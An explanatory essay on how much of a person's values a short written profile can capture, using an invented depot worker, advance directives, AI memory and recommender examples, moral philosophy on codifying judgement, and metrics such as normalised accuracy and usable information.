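# How Much of a Person's Values a Short Written Profile Can Capture

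## What a written value profile is and who uses one

A written value profile is a description, from a sentence to a page long, of what one person cares about. Someone else, or a computer program, reads it to predict what that person would choose, or to choose for them. Doctors and families have used such documents for decades when a patient could no longer speak. More recently, profiles have spread to video sites, chat assistants and survey research, because language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a text) can both write and read them. A profile is far shorter than the evidence it is based on, so it leaves out some of what that evidence shows about the person.

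Irene Kowal, an invented example, is 58 and runs the parts store at a bus depot. Her profile is 80 words long:

> Irene puts her family first, especially her younger brother, who depends on her. She wants to run her own life and dislikes owing anyone a favour. She tells people the truth even when it hurts her, and expects the same from them. She values money for security, not for show. She distrusts anyone who claims to know what is good for other people. She would rather do a small useful thing than win praise for a large one.

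Suppose a colleague asks Irene to back up a false account of how a van got its dent, and offers to take her weekend shifts in return. Anyone who has read her profile can predict that she will refuse, because she tells the truth even when it hurts her, she dislikes owing favours, and nothing in the profile favours accepting. If a depot two hours away offers her a better-paid job, a reader can predict only tentatively that she will stay near her brother, because she also wants security and the higher wage might be the best way of looking after him. Now suppose Irene has a stroke and cannot speak or swallow, and her doctors ask whether to go on feeding her through a tube. The 80-word profile doesn't settle what she would want. One reader could argue from her independence that she would want them to stop, while another could argue from her brother's need of her that she would want every chance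 of recovery.

### The basic terms

A value here means something a person treats as important across many situations, such as honesty, family or independence. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, notes that most psychologists now distinguish "value", a quality of an object, from "values", the broad goals and principles that guide a person. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, follow the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who described 19 values that people everywhere hold to some degree. People rank their values differently, so knowing that Irene values honesty is not much use without some idea of what she would give up for it.

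A preference is a ranking of particular options, such as one treatment over another or an old job over a new one. Values explain some preferences but have little to do with others (tea over coffee, for most people). Inferring values from preferences is also unreliable, because different sets of values can lie behind the same answers, as Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues point out in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025). For example, someone might turn down a distant job for her brother's sake, or because she distrusts the manager who offered it.

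The source record is the fuller material from which somebody writes a profile. It may consist of ratings, choices, questionnaire answers or an interview. Poole and Jahanbakhsh use a 57-item questionnaire in which people read short portraits and rate, from 1 to 6, how much each one resembles them. The software averages the answers for each value and compares the result with the person's overall average. A high score therefore means that the person ranks the value above their other values, not that they rank it higher than other people do. One version of the resulting profile serves the same purpose as Irene's paragraph but is a list of all 19 values, each with a definition and a label ranging from "Strongly prioritizes" to "Much lower priority".

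The reader is the person or model that uses the profile to predict or decide; technical papers call a model that does this a decoder. Sorensen and colleagues start from people's ratings of, for example, possibly offensive comments or moral questions. One language model writes a profile from some of a person's ratings, and a second model, the reader, uses the profile to predict the rest. The remaining ratings are held-out choices, meaning real choices by the person that neither the writer nor the reader has seen. They are held out because a profile that only repeated the answers it was based on would look very accurate if tested on those answers. A fair test for Irene would compare a profile written from a March interview with what she did in April.

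### Tastes, demographics and personality

A short description of Irene could cover her tastes, demographics or personality without describing her values. It could say that she likes brass bands and detective series set in cold places, that she is a 58-year-old woman who left school at 16 and rents a flat, or that she is quiet, punctual and slow to trust.

A person's tastes help predict their choices within one domain. Spotify's *A New Era of Personalization* announced an editable "Taste Profile" of a listener and gave as examples a growing interest in 1990s alternative rock, upbeat tracks for marathon training and news podcasts on the way to work. Such a profile is useful for picking the next song, but nobody could infer Irene's answer about the distant job from her taste for brass bands.

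Demographic facts, such as age, sex, country or education, place a person in groups whose members often disagree with one another. These facts can still predict a person's views well when the group mostly agrees, as supporters of a political party do on political questions. Sorensen and colleagues also make a moral argument for describing people by their values. People can choose, at least in part, what they stand for, but not where they were born or what opportunities they had. A description based on values may therefore be easier to justify to the person it describes.

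Personality is closer to values and easier to confuse with them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale from personality psychology that runs from passing moods to broad, stable traits, with a person's goals in between. A trait is a way of behaving and doesn't specify the reason for it. Irene may be punctual because she respects other people's time or because a supervisor once humiliated her for being late.

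Real profiles mix all of these, partly because people do when they talk. Dash and colleagues analysed 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from data donated by 80 users. About 28 percent of the entries held personal data such as names, and 52 percent held something about the user's state of mind. Of the state-of-mind entries, nearly three quarters recorded desires and 11 percent recorded beliefs, the category in which the researchers placed values. Beliefs therefore made up about 6 percent of all entries, although some of the desires would surely count as values too.

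Profiles also mix these kinds of statements because a reader often needs facts and habits as much as principles. Some statements belong to more than one kind. "I'm vegetarian", a common example of something an assistant should remember, could express a conviction about animals, a dislike of meat, a religious rule or a doctor's order. The difference hardly matters for a dinner recommendation, but it matters a good deal for a question about leather shoes.

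### Four uses

A recommender system picks the videos, films or songs that a service shows to each user. Most such systems represent the user as numbers that no person can interpret, but *SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) studies recommenders that work from a text about the user's preferences. A language model usually writes this text, and the recommender uses it to find matching items. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, from Google (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), describes a model that summarises a viewer's interests from the titles of videos they have watched. *CLEAR*, from Meta (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026), describes short interest labels, in use on Instagram and Facebook, which users can correct, for instance by removing reality TV and adding painting. These are profiles of taste, and a mistake usually leads to a few dull suggestions. Mistakes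 are more serious when someone has asked to avoid a distressing subject; one of the requests that *SteerEval* tests is for no films in which the dog dies.

An advance directive is a legal document about future medical care. The National Cancer Institute's *Advance Directives* distinguishes a living will, which states the treatments a person would accept, from a durable power of attorney for health care, which names a surrogate to decide for them. The patient writes the directive, often by filling in a form, and the doctors and the surrogate read it. Most living wills thus record preferences, though some guidance includes direct questions about values. A tip sheet from the National Institute on Aging (2018), for example, has a question about whether a person's main desire is for the most days of life or for quality of life as they see it. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted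 Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) opens with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She had left no directive, and her husband and parents disagreed strongly about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A wrong guess could keep S alive in a condition she would have refused or end a life she would have wanted to keep.

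A personalised assistant is a chat program that adapts its answers to what it has stored about the user. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that builds ChatGPT's memory from past conversations, and a summary page where users can check and correct the result. The technology site Thurrott reported the launch of that page in June 2026. Software therefore does most of the writing. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* contrasts this with custom instructions, which users write themselves. In OpenAI's example of an error, a user who is home from a trip asks for takeaway food and gets a list of restaurants in Singapore. An error about values is harder to notice than this one. If an assistant had wrongly recorded that Irene puts her career first, it would favour the distant job whenever she asked for advice, and she might never find out why.

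A persona is a description of a person that a researcher writes, often from demographic facts alone, and gives to a language model so that the model answers survey questions as that person. No one acts on a single answer, and the person described, if there is one, will probably never hear of it. Mistakes harm those who rely on the totals and groups whose views the totals get wrong. Sorensen and colleagues warn of misrepresentation whenever simulated answers replace real ones. Random mistakes across a thousand personas partly cancel out, but a larger sample does not remove mistakes that are all in the same direction.

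### What a language model does with a description

In most of these uses, the reader of the profile is or could be a language model. A language model computes how probable each possible next word (or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. The program running the model adds one of the likely words to the text and repeats the calculation. To use a profile, the program puts it in the prompt, the text the model starts from, usually before the question. The probabilities for the answer then depend on both the profile and the question.

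Sorensen and colleagues asked their model whether choosing not to get a vaccine is moral, immoral or dependent on context. The model gave "immoral" a probability of 94 percent when the profile described someone who puts the collective good above individual needs, and gave "moral" 92 percent when it described a strong believer in individual liberty. The researchers had already trained the model on the profiles and ratings of many other people, so an ordinary chatbot with the same profile in its prompt might not shift as much.

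Putting a description in a prompt doesn't change the model, so the program has to supply the description again for the next conversation. The description affects the answer because of patterns in the text the model learnt from. For example, people who write about liberty in certain terms tend to write certain things about vaccines. The model also uses these patterns to fill gaps in the description, sometimes wrongly. Irene's profile says she distrusts anyone who claims to know what is good for other people, and a model might well infer that she opposes vaccination, even though she could hold that view and still have had every vaccine her doctor offered.

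The wording around a profile can vary as much as the profile itself. The sample prompts in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) include a role-play about a man who rates a value 6 out of 6, a bare statement that "You value" something, and a mock survey in which a question about the value is already answered "Strongly agree". All of them convey roughly the same fact about a person, but a model may not respond to them alike. Instead of prompting a model for an answer, some recommenders convert the profile and each film's description into lists of numbers and rank the films by how close their numbers are to the profile's.

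### Three stages of loss

*Enough* (Fagerlin and Schneider, 2004), which argues against the policy of promoting living wills, lists what must happen for a living will to work. People must have one, decide what treatment they would want, and state it accurately and clearly. The document must then reach those who make the decision, and they must understand and heed it. With small changes, the same requirements apply to any value profile, and they fall into three stages at which information can be lost. The person may never say or show it, the writer may leave it out, or the reader may fail to use it. The answer to the question about Irene's feeding tube can go wrong at any of these stages.

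Irene may never have thought about feeding tubes, or may never have told anyone her view. In either case, the source record contains nothing on the matter, and even a careful writer or reader can't fill the gap. Readers can also easily mistake silence for indifference. Someone who never mentions religion at the depot may pray every night. In *Value Faces* (2026), language models score people's values from their conversations, and the instructions require "no data" instead of a low score for a value that never came up.

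Suppose Irene told an interviewer that her mother had lived for four years on a feeding tube, and that she herself would not want a week of it. The writer, who had 80 words, turned this into "She wants to run her own life", which leaves out her view on feeding tubes. People who write their own profiles can make the same kind of omission, even when they know what they want. Writers also add things. Dash and colleagues found that after a user asked ChatGPT for bands like Nirvana, it stored a memory that the user likes Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but the user may have been choosing music for somebody else's party. A false addition can do more harm than an omission, because the reader has little reason to doubt it.

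In the remaining case, the profile contains the sentence about Irene's mother, but Irene's brother, her surrogate, cannot bear to lose her and never opens the document. Or a language model gives more weight to the line about family and answers that the feeding should continue. Poole and Jahanbakhsh try to prevent the model's error by including in the prompt, instead of the whole list, only the two values that are both relevant to the question and important to the person.

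To find out why a reader got one of Irene's answers wrong, one can give the same profile to another reader. If a more careful reader gets the answer right, the profile was good enough and the first reader made the mistake. If nobody can get it right, one can check the source record to see whether the writer left the answer out or Irene never gave it. The remedy depends on the cause, since a longer interview with Irene would not help if her brother will not open the document. Right answers need checking too, because a reader who assumes that Irene wants what most people want will often be right about her without having learnt anything from her profile.

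## What a statement of values leaves undecided

A profile can be true, sincere and carefully read, and still leave open what the person would choose. Irene could have meant every word of hers. The profile leaves choices open because of the kind of thing people write when they describe their values, and a reader can see much of what is undecided without testing the profile on a real choice.

### Rankings and exchange rates

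Amir and Beth, also invented, both rank family above career and career above the environment. Each of them gives every value a weight, a number for how much one unit of change in it matters, and each person's three weights add up to 1. Both are offered the same job, which would make family life worse by 1 unit, improve their career by 1.5 units and leave the environment as it is. The total effect is the sum of each change multiplied by its weight, and each person accepts the job if their total is above zero.

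| | Family | Career | Environment | Total effect of the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | −0.45 + 0.525 = +0.075 |
| Beth | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.70 + 0.30 = −0.40 |

Amir accepts and Beth refuses, although "family first, then career, then the environment" is true of both. The ranking leaves out how much someone must gain on one objective to make up for a loss on another, which Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, calls a value trade-off. Amir needs about 1.3 units of career (0.45 divided by 0.35) to make up for each unit of family life he gives up, while Beth needs 3.5.

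The ranking alone determines how people would respond to some offers. If the job improved their careers by only 0.9 units, Amir, Beth and everyone else with the same ranking would refuse, because a smaller gain on a less important value can't make up for a larger loss on a more important one. At 1.5 units, the decision depends on the weights. If all the sets of weights that fit the ranking are equally common, about 31 percent of the people who hold it would take the job. A reader who knows only the ranking should therefore guess that Amir will refuse, even though he would accept.

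Most choices are easier than this one. In *Trade-Offs for Ordinal Ranking Methods in Multi-criteria Decisions*, Danielson and Ekenberg (2017) simulated decision-makers with random hidden weights. They then replaced those weights with standard ones calculated from the ranking alone and counted how often the best option stayed the same. With three criteria and three options, it stayed the same 87 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the formula and on how they generated the hidden weights. Equal weights, which ignore the ranking, gave the same best option 73 to 78 percent of the time. With 15 options there are more close contests, and the figures fell to 76 to 81 percent with the ranking and 57 to 66 percent without it. A ranking therefore helps considerably, but the simulated people were easier to predict than real ones because they only added up weighted scores.

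A writer can restore some of the information that a ranking leaves out. In *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, a survey of methods for decisions with several criteria, Danielson (2023) points out that a ranking can't show that the first item is far ahead while the next two are almost tied. One remedy he describes is to have people sort cards, one for each criterion, and put blank cards wherever they feel a large gap. In a profile, the phrase "far more than" could mark such a gap.

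Even when a profile says how much more one value matters than another, the reader needs to know which amounts the writer had in mind. Missing one Sunday lunch a month and moving to another country are both losses to family life, so the reader can't work out which trade-offs someone would accept from "family matters twice as much as career" without knowing how much family and how much career are being compared. A sentence such as "she would give up £3,000 a year to live ten minutes from her brother instead of an hour away" is more useful than a percentage, but few people describe themselves like that unless somebody asks.

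### Thresholds, exceptions and vague words

Adding up weighted scores assumes that enough of one good thing can make up for the loss of another. Danielson contrasts this kind of model with others that contain thresholds or vetoes. Irene might trade some evenings with her brother for better pay, yet refuse at any wage a job from which she couldn't reach him within an hour. No fixed weight describes this, because a high enough wage would always outweigh the distance. Her profile accurately puts family first, but it omits that she has a limit and where that limit is. A reader who knew the limit could easily predict her answer to the offer from the depot two hours away.

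Suppose Irene's profile describes her as someone who tells people the truth. She has an aunt with dementia who asks every morning where her husband is. He died nine years ago, and Irene answers that he is at work. She wouldn't think this made her profile false, and she probably wasn't thinking of her aunt when she described herself. Most people hold general principles that allow exceptions they didn't have in mind when stating them. In *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, Väyrynen gives the example of the principle that we should not hurt others, which people recognise may need sharpening to allow for self-defence.

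Other statements hold only under conditions the writer takes for granted. Irene values money for security. She takes every overtime shift when she has two weeks' wages in the bank, and goes home at five when she has a year's wages saved. Her values are the same in both cases, but a reader who doesn't know her bank balance can't tell whether she will work overtime.

Vague words cause a different problem, because the reader may not notice that anything is missing. Two patients might each write in a living will that they want treatment as long as they have "a reasonable quality of life". One means that she can recognise her children and talk to them, and the other means that he can live at home without help. If a stroke left them both alert and talkative but unable to wash or dress, she would want treatment and he would not. A doctor could have prevented this confusion by asking them beforehand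 what they meant. Some vagueness would still remain, because the woman probably couldn't say how many lucid hours a week would be enough. She has never had to decide.

Finally, two true statements about a person can call for opposite actions. Irene puts her family first, and she tells the truth even when it hurts her. Her brother has driven into a neighbour's gate and wants her to say that he was at home all evening. Neither statement settles whether she would tell a truth that hurts him. In a sample of 10,000 opening messages to a chatbot, Poole and Jahanbakhsh found values in tension in a quarter of the requests for personal advice. Sorensen and colleagues leave the question of how to handle conflicting values in a profile to future work.

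### How much fits in 200 words

Another sentence or two would close most of these gaps, but a rough calculation suggests that profiles fail for some reason other than being short. Schwartz's 19 values can be put in about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ different orders, so picking out one order takes about 57 bits, the base-2 logarithm of that number. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

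In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated how many bits of information written English carries. He had a person guess a text one letter at a time, because the easier a letter is to guess, the less information it carries. When the guesser knew about 100 of the preceding letters, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100. From the guesses, Shannon calculated that each character, counting spaces, carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) used language models as the guessers and got results within Shannon's range when the models saw 100 preceding characters. The estimate kept falling slowly as the models saw more of the text.

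An average English word takes up 5.5 characters, counting the space after it, so 200 words come to 1,100 characters. At Shannon's rates, they hold between 660 and 1,430 bits, enough to encode a ranking of all 19 values at least 11 times. Profiles are full of stock phrases and may carry less information than ordinary prose, but even at half of Shannon's lower rate, 200 words would hold 330 bits.

Rough exchange rates between the values would also fit in Irene's 80 words. A ranking of 19 values has 18 gaps between neighbours, and describing each gap as one of eight sizes takes 3 bits, or 54 bits in all. The ranking and exchange rates together need about 111 bits. Her 80 words, at a little over 400 characters, could in theory hold roughly 250 to 550 bits.

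Everyone's choices follow some pattern, which limits the space needed to describe their exceptions and conditions. Most facts make no difference to most choices, and one sentence can cover a thousand situations that a person treats alike. Without any pattern, the exceptions and conditions could take up any amount of space. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a situation, such as whether the person's brother is ill or whether anyone else will find out, combine into more than a million situations, and a separate, unrelated answer for each would fill a book of nearly 200,000 words.

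In a profile of ordinary length, then, space matters less than whether the writer knows what to include. Irene could have covered feeding tubes in a dozen words if she had foreseen that anyone would ask about them.

The information also has to be in a form that the reader can use. An 18-digit number could specify Irene's ranking, but only if the writer and the reader had the same numbered list of all possible rankings. Shannon described a milder version of this problem. He took a passage of 129 letters and replaced each letter that his guesser had guessed correctly with a dash, which left 40 letters. A mathematically identical twin of the guesser, who would always make the same guesses, could restore the whole passage, but another person would fill in some of the dashes differently.

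"She puts her family first" is short for much the same reason. The reader has to fill in what families can ask of people, how often, and how much people should give up for them. A reader whose assumptions are close to Irene's will get most of this right, but one whose family expects more or less will mispredict her choices, even though the sentence is true.

Giving a language model more of a person's profile can make its advice reflect their values less accurately. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had a model give advice on invented dilemmas, while a second model scored how strongly each answer expressed the relevant values. They compared the order of those scores with the person's own ranking of the values, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.13 with no information about the person, 0.29 with the description of all 19 values, and 0.37 with only a few values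 chosen to suit the question.

The two kinds of prompt differed in more than length. The shorter one also named relevant values that the person cared little about, and the match got worse when the researchers removed those values. They measured which values the advice expressed, not what the person would have decided. Because the match score depends only on the order of the values, an answer suited to Amir and one suited to Beth could score equally well. The shorter prompt also did slightly better on a second measure, which the researchers added to catch differences of degree.

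### Whether good judgement can be codified

A patient writer could go on adding exchange rates, limits and exceptions. The philosopher John McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that no such list could ever capture a mature moral outlook. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If a set of principles captured someone's outlook, anyone could work out that person's judgement of a case by applying the principles mechanically to the facts.
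2. However subtle the principles are, there will be cases in which the result strikes their own author as wrong.
3. The author need not have changed their mind. The principles may never have expressed what the author thought.
4. Therefore no set of principles captures the outlook.

McDowell also describes how people choose between concerns without a fixed ranking. Someone about to leave for a party learns that a friend is in trouble. Several concerns could apply, and the person acts on one of them because the friend's distress stands out as the fact that matters. If the person's outlook can't be codified, no ranking drawn up in advance could settle which concern should take priority in every situation.

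The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise, which McDowell doesn't prove. He expects anyone without a prejudice in favour of rules to find it plausible. He spends much of the paper answering the objection that judgement without a rule would be arbitrary. He borrows an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a pupil learning to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6 and so on correctly up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008, believing that he is still doing the same thing. No finite run of correct answers rules this out, and neither does the pupil's own statement that he is adding 2 each time. Even in arithmetic, people rely on a shared sense of what counts as going on in the same way, so relying on one is not a special fault of moral judgement. This answer seems to show that judgement without a code can be rational. Whether every code runs into a case its author would reject is still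 a matter of experience, and the aunt with dementia is one small piece of evidence that McDowell is right.

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known critic of moral principles, objects to them on different grounds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* explains, he starts from the holism of reasons, the view that a fact that counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing in another, or count against it. The fact that an action is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it for someone protesting against an unjust law. Dancy argues that if ordinary reasons vary in this way, we have no good ground for supposing that moral reasons don't. A principle, however, requires a fact to count the same way every time. He concludes that moral thought doesn't depend on a supply of principles, though he allows that a few reasons may never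 vary.

Amir and Beth disagreed about how much a better career was worth, but they agreed that it was a good thing. If Dancy is right, circumstances can change not only how much a consideration matters but also whether it counts for or against a choice. For Irene, living near her brother is normally a reason to take a job. If he told her that he wanted to manage on his own for a while, it could become a reason against taking it.

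Generalists, who defend principles, reply that a principle can mention the circumstances. "Being near her brother counts in favour of a job, unless he has asked for some distance" gives the right answer in both situations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), those drawn to holism agree that specific features of the context typically explain why a reason changes. Anyone who can identify those features can write them into the principle. A critic can answer that the exception will need its own exception (he may have asked for distance only because he was ashamed of being ill), and that the exceptions may never end. McDowell adds that any general formula will contain words that have hard cases, as "distance" does.

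Generalists also distinguish between using a principle to explain what makes actions right and using it to guide decisions. "Buy low and sell high" explains success on the stock market but is hopeless as advice, whereas "have a diversified portfolio" is useful advice even though applying it takes judgement. McDowell argues against a code that anyone could apply mechanically. His argument doesn't rule out a guide that leaves room for judgement, such as a value profile.

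The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Both generally accept that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. So in theory, a complete table could list every situation with the right verdict beside it, much like the table of a million answers. Neither side would count this table as a set of principles, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and would explain nothing. The philosopher Richard Holton takes a position in between, that some principle explains each moral truth but no finite set explains them all.

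Ridge and McKeever (2006), in *Principled Ethics*, defend "generalism as a regulative ideal", meaning a goal to work towards whether or not anyone reaches it. This is probably the most useful attitude for someone writing a profile, since it means treating each surprising choice the person makes as a reason to improve the description. Whether the description could in theory be finished matters less here, because nobody will finish it in 200 words.

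### Predicting someone without a complete code

Prediction requires less accuracy than codification. A code fails if it gives the wrong answer in one case out of twenty, but a profile with the same error rate would be an excellent predictor. Even a much less accurate profile would be worth having if the reader predicted better with it than without it.

McDowell's argument is compatible with predicting people. He thinks we are right to be confident that the pupil will write 1002 after 1000, but that this confidence doesn't come from having found a rule at work in the pupil's mind. Similarly, an old friend who has seen how Irene treats frightened people could predict what she will say to her aunt without being able to state any rule about when she lies.

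McDowell's remarks on teaching suggest that examples could help a profile convey some of this knowledge. He writes that when people try to put a view of how to live into words, their generalisations are approximate at best, and their examples come with an "and so on" that needs a cooperative hearer. Irene's profile has no examples. If it included what she tells her aunt, a good reader might work out how she would treat a confused customer at the depot, but a bad one might conclude that she lies whenever it is convenient.

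Predicting what someone will do is in one respect harder than choosing on their behalf, because people don't always do what they think is right. Irene might back up her colleague's story about the dented van because she is tired and wants the weekend off. A reader predicting her actions has to allow for such lapses, but someone choosing for her should ignore them and go by what she would stand by on reflection. The same profile can therefore lead to two different answers about the same situation.

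The mistakes are also unlikely to be spread evenly, because general statements work best in the situations the writer had in mind, which are mostly familiar ones. Irene's 80 words might guide a reader well for years on shift swaps and job offers, then fail on the decision about the feeding tube, when she can no longer correct a mistake.

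## How to measure what a profile loses

How much a profile loses depends on the question, since the same profile can work for questions about swapping shifts and fail for questions about a feeding tube. Measuring the loss therefore starts with a list of questions, and the result applies only to similar questions.

### Setting up the test

Someone who wants to test a profile can proceed as follows:

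1. Fix the set of questions that the profile must answer.
2. Collect the person's real choices on those questions, and keep some of them from both the writer and the reader.
3. Find the baseline, which is the score a reader gets with no information about the individual.
4. Find the test-retest ceiling by asking the person the same questions again.
5. Give the same reader the profile and, separately, the source record, and compare the scores.

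The test questions should match what the profile will be used for. If a program uses the profile to manage Irene's working life, the test might have 60 questions about shifts and one about moving to another depot. A plain average would count the move as one question in 61, although a mistake about it could harm her more than a dozen bad shift swaps would. The tester can give such questions more weight or report them separately, but should decide this before seeing any results, to avoid the temptation to keep the questions on which the profile did well. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) registered in advance the outcomes they would score in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, a test of language models that imitate particular people.

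Test answers are hard to hide because the reader may find the same answer elsewhere in the material. If an interviewer asks Irene whether her mother had a job and the test asks it again in other words, the reader can copy her answer. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) predicted survey answers from interviews. They used an interview script that other researchers had written for another purpose, and in a revised version of the study they dropped survey questions that nearly repeated an interview question. When the reader is a model trained for the task, the tester has to hold out people as well as answers. Sorensen and colleagues trained their reader on half of the raters and tested it on the other half.

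Some baselines are much easier to beat than others. The easiest is random guessing. Peng and colleagues also used a language model with no description of the person, and the same model with only demographic facts. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) predicted the item mean, or average answer to each question, for everyone. They calculated it from other people's answers so that a person's own answer could not leak into the prediction. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) similarly uses how often other respondents chose each answer.

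A language model with no description is a risky baseline to use alone, because it may be poor at predicting what most people choose. A profile of almost anyone would then improve its guesses. To check, the tester can give the reader a stranger's profile and score the predictions against Irene's choices. If the score is hardly lower than with Irene's own profile, her profile was helping through information about people in general rather than about her. Ahn and colleagues ran a similar check by reassigning a model's predictions to other participants in the same study.

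The ceiling is needed because people don't always repeat their own answers. Park and colleagues asked their participants the same questions again after two weeks. The interval has to be a compromise because people may remember their answers after a day and may have changed their minds after a year. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) treats repeat consistency as a lower bound on how reliable the answers were, because some of the differences are real changes of opinion. For many important choices, the ceiling can't be measured directly. If Irene were offered the distant job a second time, she would remember the first offer, so the tester has to estimate her consistency from smaller decisions.

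The final comparison needs the same reader throughout, because a more capable reader could make a bad profile look better than the interview it came from. Even a single reader may handle one format better than another, so Sorensen and colleagues trained one copy of the same model to read profiles and another to read examples.

### Normalised accuracy

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of the person's answers that the reader predicts correctly. Park and colleagues divide it by the share of questions the person answers the same way when asked again, and call the result normalised accuracy. A value of 100 percent means the reader predicts the person's answers as well as the person repeats them.

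Suppose Irene answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gives the same answer to 75 of them two weeks later. A reader with her profile predicts 66 of her answers correctly, so the profile's normalised accuracy is 66 divided by 75, or 88 percent. This overstates how much the profile captures of what is stable about her, because flipping a coin would get about 50 right, and always choosing the most popular answer might get 60.

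| | Answers right | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap between baseline and ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50 | 67% | below zero |
| Most popular answer | 60 | 80% | 0% |
| Reader with Irene's profile | 66 | 88% | 40% |
| Irene, two weeks later | 75 | 100% | 100% |

Dividing by 75 allows for Irene's inconsistency, but it still counts the points a reader can score without knowing her. The last column excludes those points. The profile raised the score by 6 of a possible 15 points, or 40 percent. In the revised version of their paper, Park and colleagues report raw accuracy beside people's own consistency, and describe some results as the share of a gap closed.

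The number of possible answers also affects the score. If each question had ten options, blind guessing would get 10 right, for a normalised accuracy of 13 percent instead of 67. Two profiles that both score 88 percent may therefore convey very different amounts if one was tested on yes-or-no questions and the other on questions with many options.

The ceiling can also be too low. Suppose Irene has an 80 percent chance of saying yes each time she answers any of a certain set of questions, whatever she said last time. Her two answers to a question will match 68 percent of the time (64 percent for two yeses and 4 percent for two noes). A reader who always predicts yes will be right 80 percent of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 118 percent (80 divided by 68). The reader beats the ceiling by always predicting her usual answer, while her own earlier answer is sometimes no. So a reader can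 score near 100 percent and still have more to learn about her.

### Usable information

Accuracy doesn't measure how confident the reader was. If a profile raises a reader's confidence in the right answer from 55 to 90 percent, accuracy stays the same because the reader was right both times. The difference would still matter to anyone acting on the prediction.

Prediction loss takes confidence into account. The reader assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability assigned to the answer the person chose. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was 50 percent, 2 bits if it was 25 percent, and 0 bits if it was 100 percent.

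When the colleague wants Irene to back up a false story about the van, a reader who knows nothing about her gives 50 percent to each answer and loses 1 bit whatever she does. With her profile, the reader gives 80 percent to a refusal. If she refuses, the reader loses only 0.32 bits, so the profile was worth 0.68 bits. If she agrees, the reader loses 2.32 bits, and the profile was worth minus 1.32 bits. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that a negative value for one case means the reader would have done better to ignore the text. If Irene refuses in about eight of ten such cases, as the reader predicted, the average loss is 0.72 bits and the profile is worth 0.28 bits per question.

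Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea into a general definition. Applied to profiles, it becomes:

usable information = average loss without the profile − average loss with the profile

Each loss is the lowest that any reader in a given class can reach, such as the class of all versions of one language model that training could produce. Sorensen and colleagues extended the definition to cases where the reader also sees a question, as it does here. They estimated the two losses by training one copy of the model with descriptions of people and another without, then testing both on new people.

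By this definition, usable information is never negative on average, because the best reader in the class can ignore an unhelpful text. An ordinary chatbot isn't the best reader in its class, so it may predict worse with a profile than without one. A tester who finds this should try another reader before blaming the writer.

Shannon's measure of information doesn't account for the reader's ability to extract that information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an enemy's encrypted messages. Anyone with unlimited computing power could work out the plans from them, so by Shannon's measure they are as informative as the plain text. But they are almost useless to a reader who can't break the code. Similarly, the 18-digit number for Irene's ranking of values contains the whole ranking but is almost useless to a reader who can't decode it.

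For the same reason, a summary can be more useful than the material it came from. Processing cannot increase information in Shannon's sense (a result called the data processing inequality), but it can increase usable information, as decrypting a message does. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that such processing only makes existing information easier to use. A reader who gets lost in a two-hour interview might therefore predict Irene better from a good one-paragraph summary of it.

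### The share a profile preserves

Sorensen and colleagues measure how much a profile preserves by dividing the usable information in the profile by the usable information in its source record. Suppose a reader's average loss on yes-or-no questions is 1.00 bit with no information about the person, 0.80 bits with all the examples in the source record, and 0.86 bits with the profile. The record then provides 0.20 bits of usable information and the profile provides 0.14 bits, so the profile preserves 0.14/0.20, or 70 percent.

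It would be easy to report this as "the profile captures 70 percent of the person's values", but the calculation doesn't support that. The denominator covers only what this reader could extract from this record about these questions. Changing the reader or the record can change the percentage considerably:

| | Loss with nothing | Loss with the record | Loss with the profile | Share preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
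| Original test | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 70% |
| Better reader, same texts | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 50% |
| Record of only three choices | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 100% |
| Long, confusing record | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 140% |

The better reader gets more out of the profile (0.20 bits instead of the original reader's 0.14), but the share falls to 50 percent because that reader gets even more out of the record. The record of three choices yields a perfect score because it contained almost nothing that the profile could lose. In the last case, the share goes above 100 percent because the profile organises material that the reader couldn't use in its original form. Anyone who publishes such a percentage should therefore publish the three losses too.

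The result depends on the test questions as much as on the reader. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) points out that the quantity depends on the distribution of the data. If all of Irene's test questions are about work, a share of 70 percent is no evidence of how well the profile captures her wishes on feeding tubes, which may not appear in the record either.

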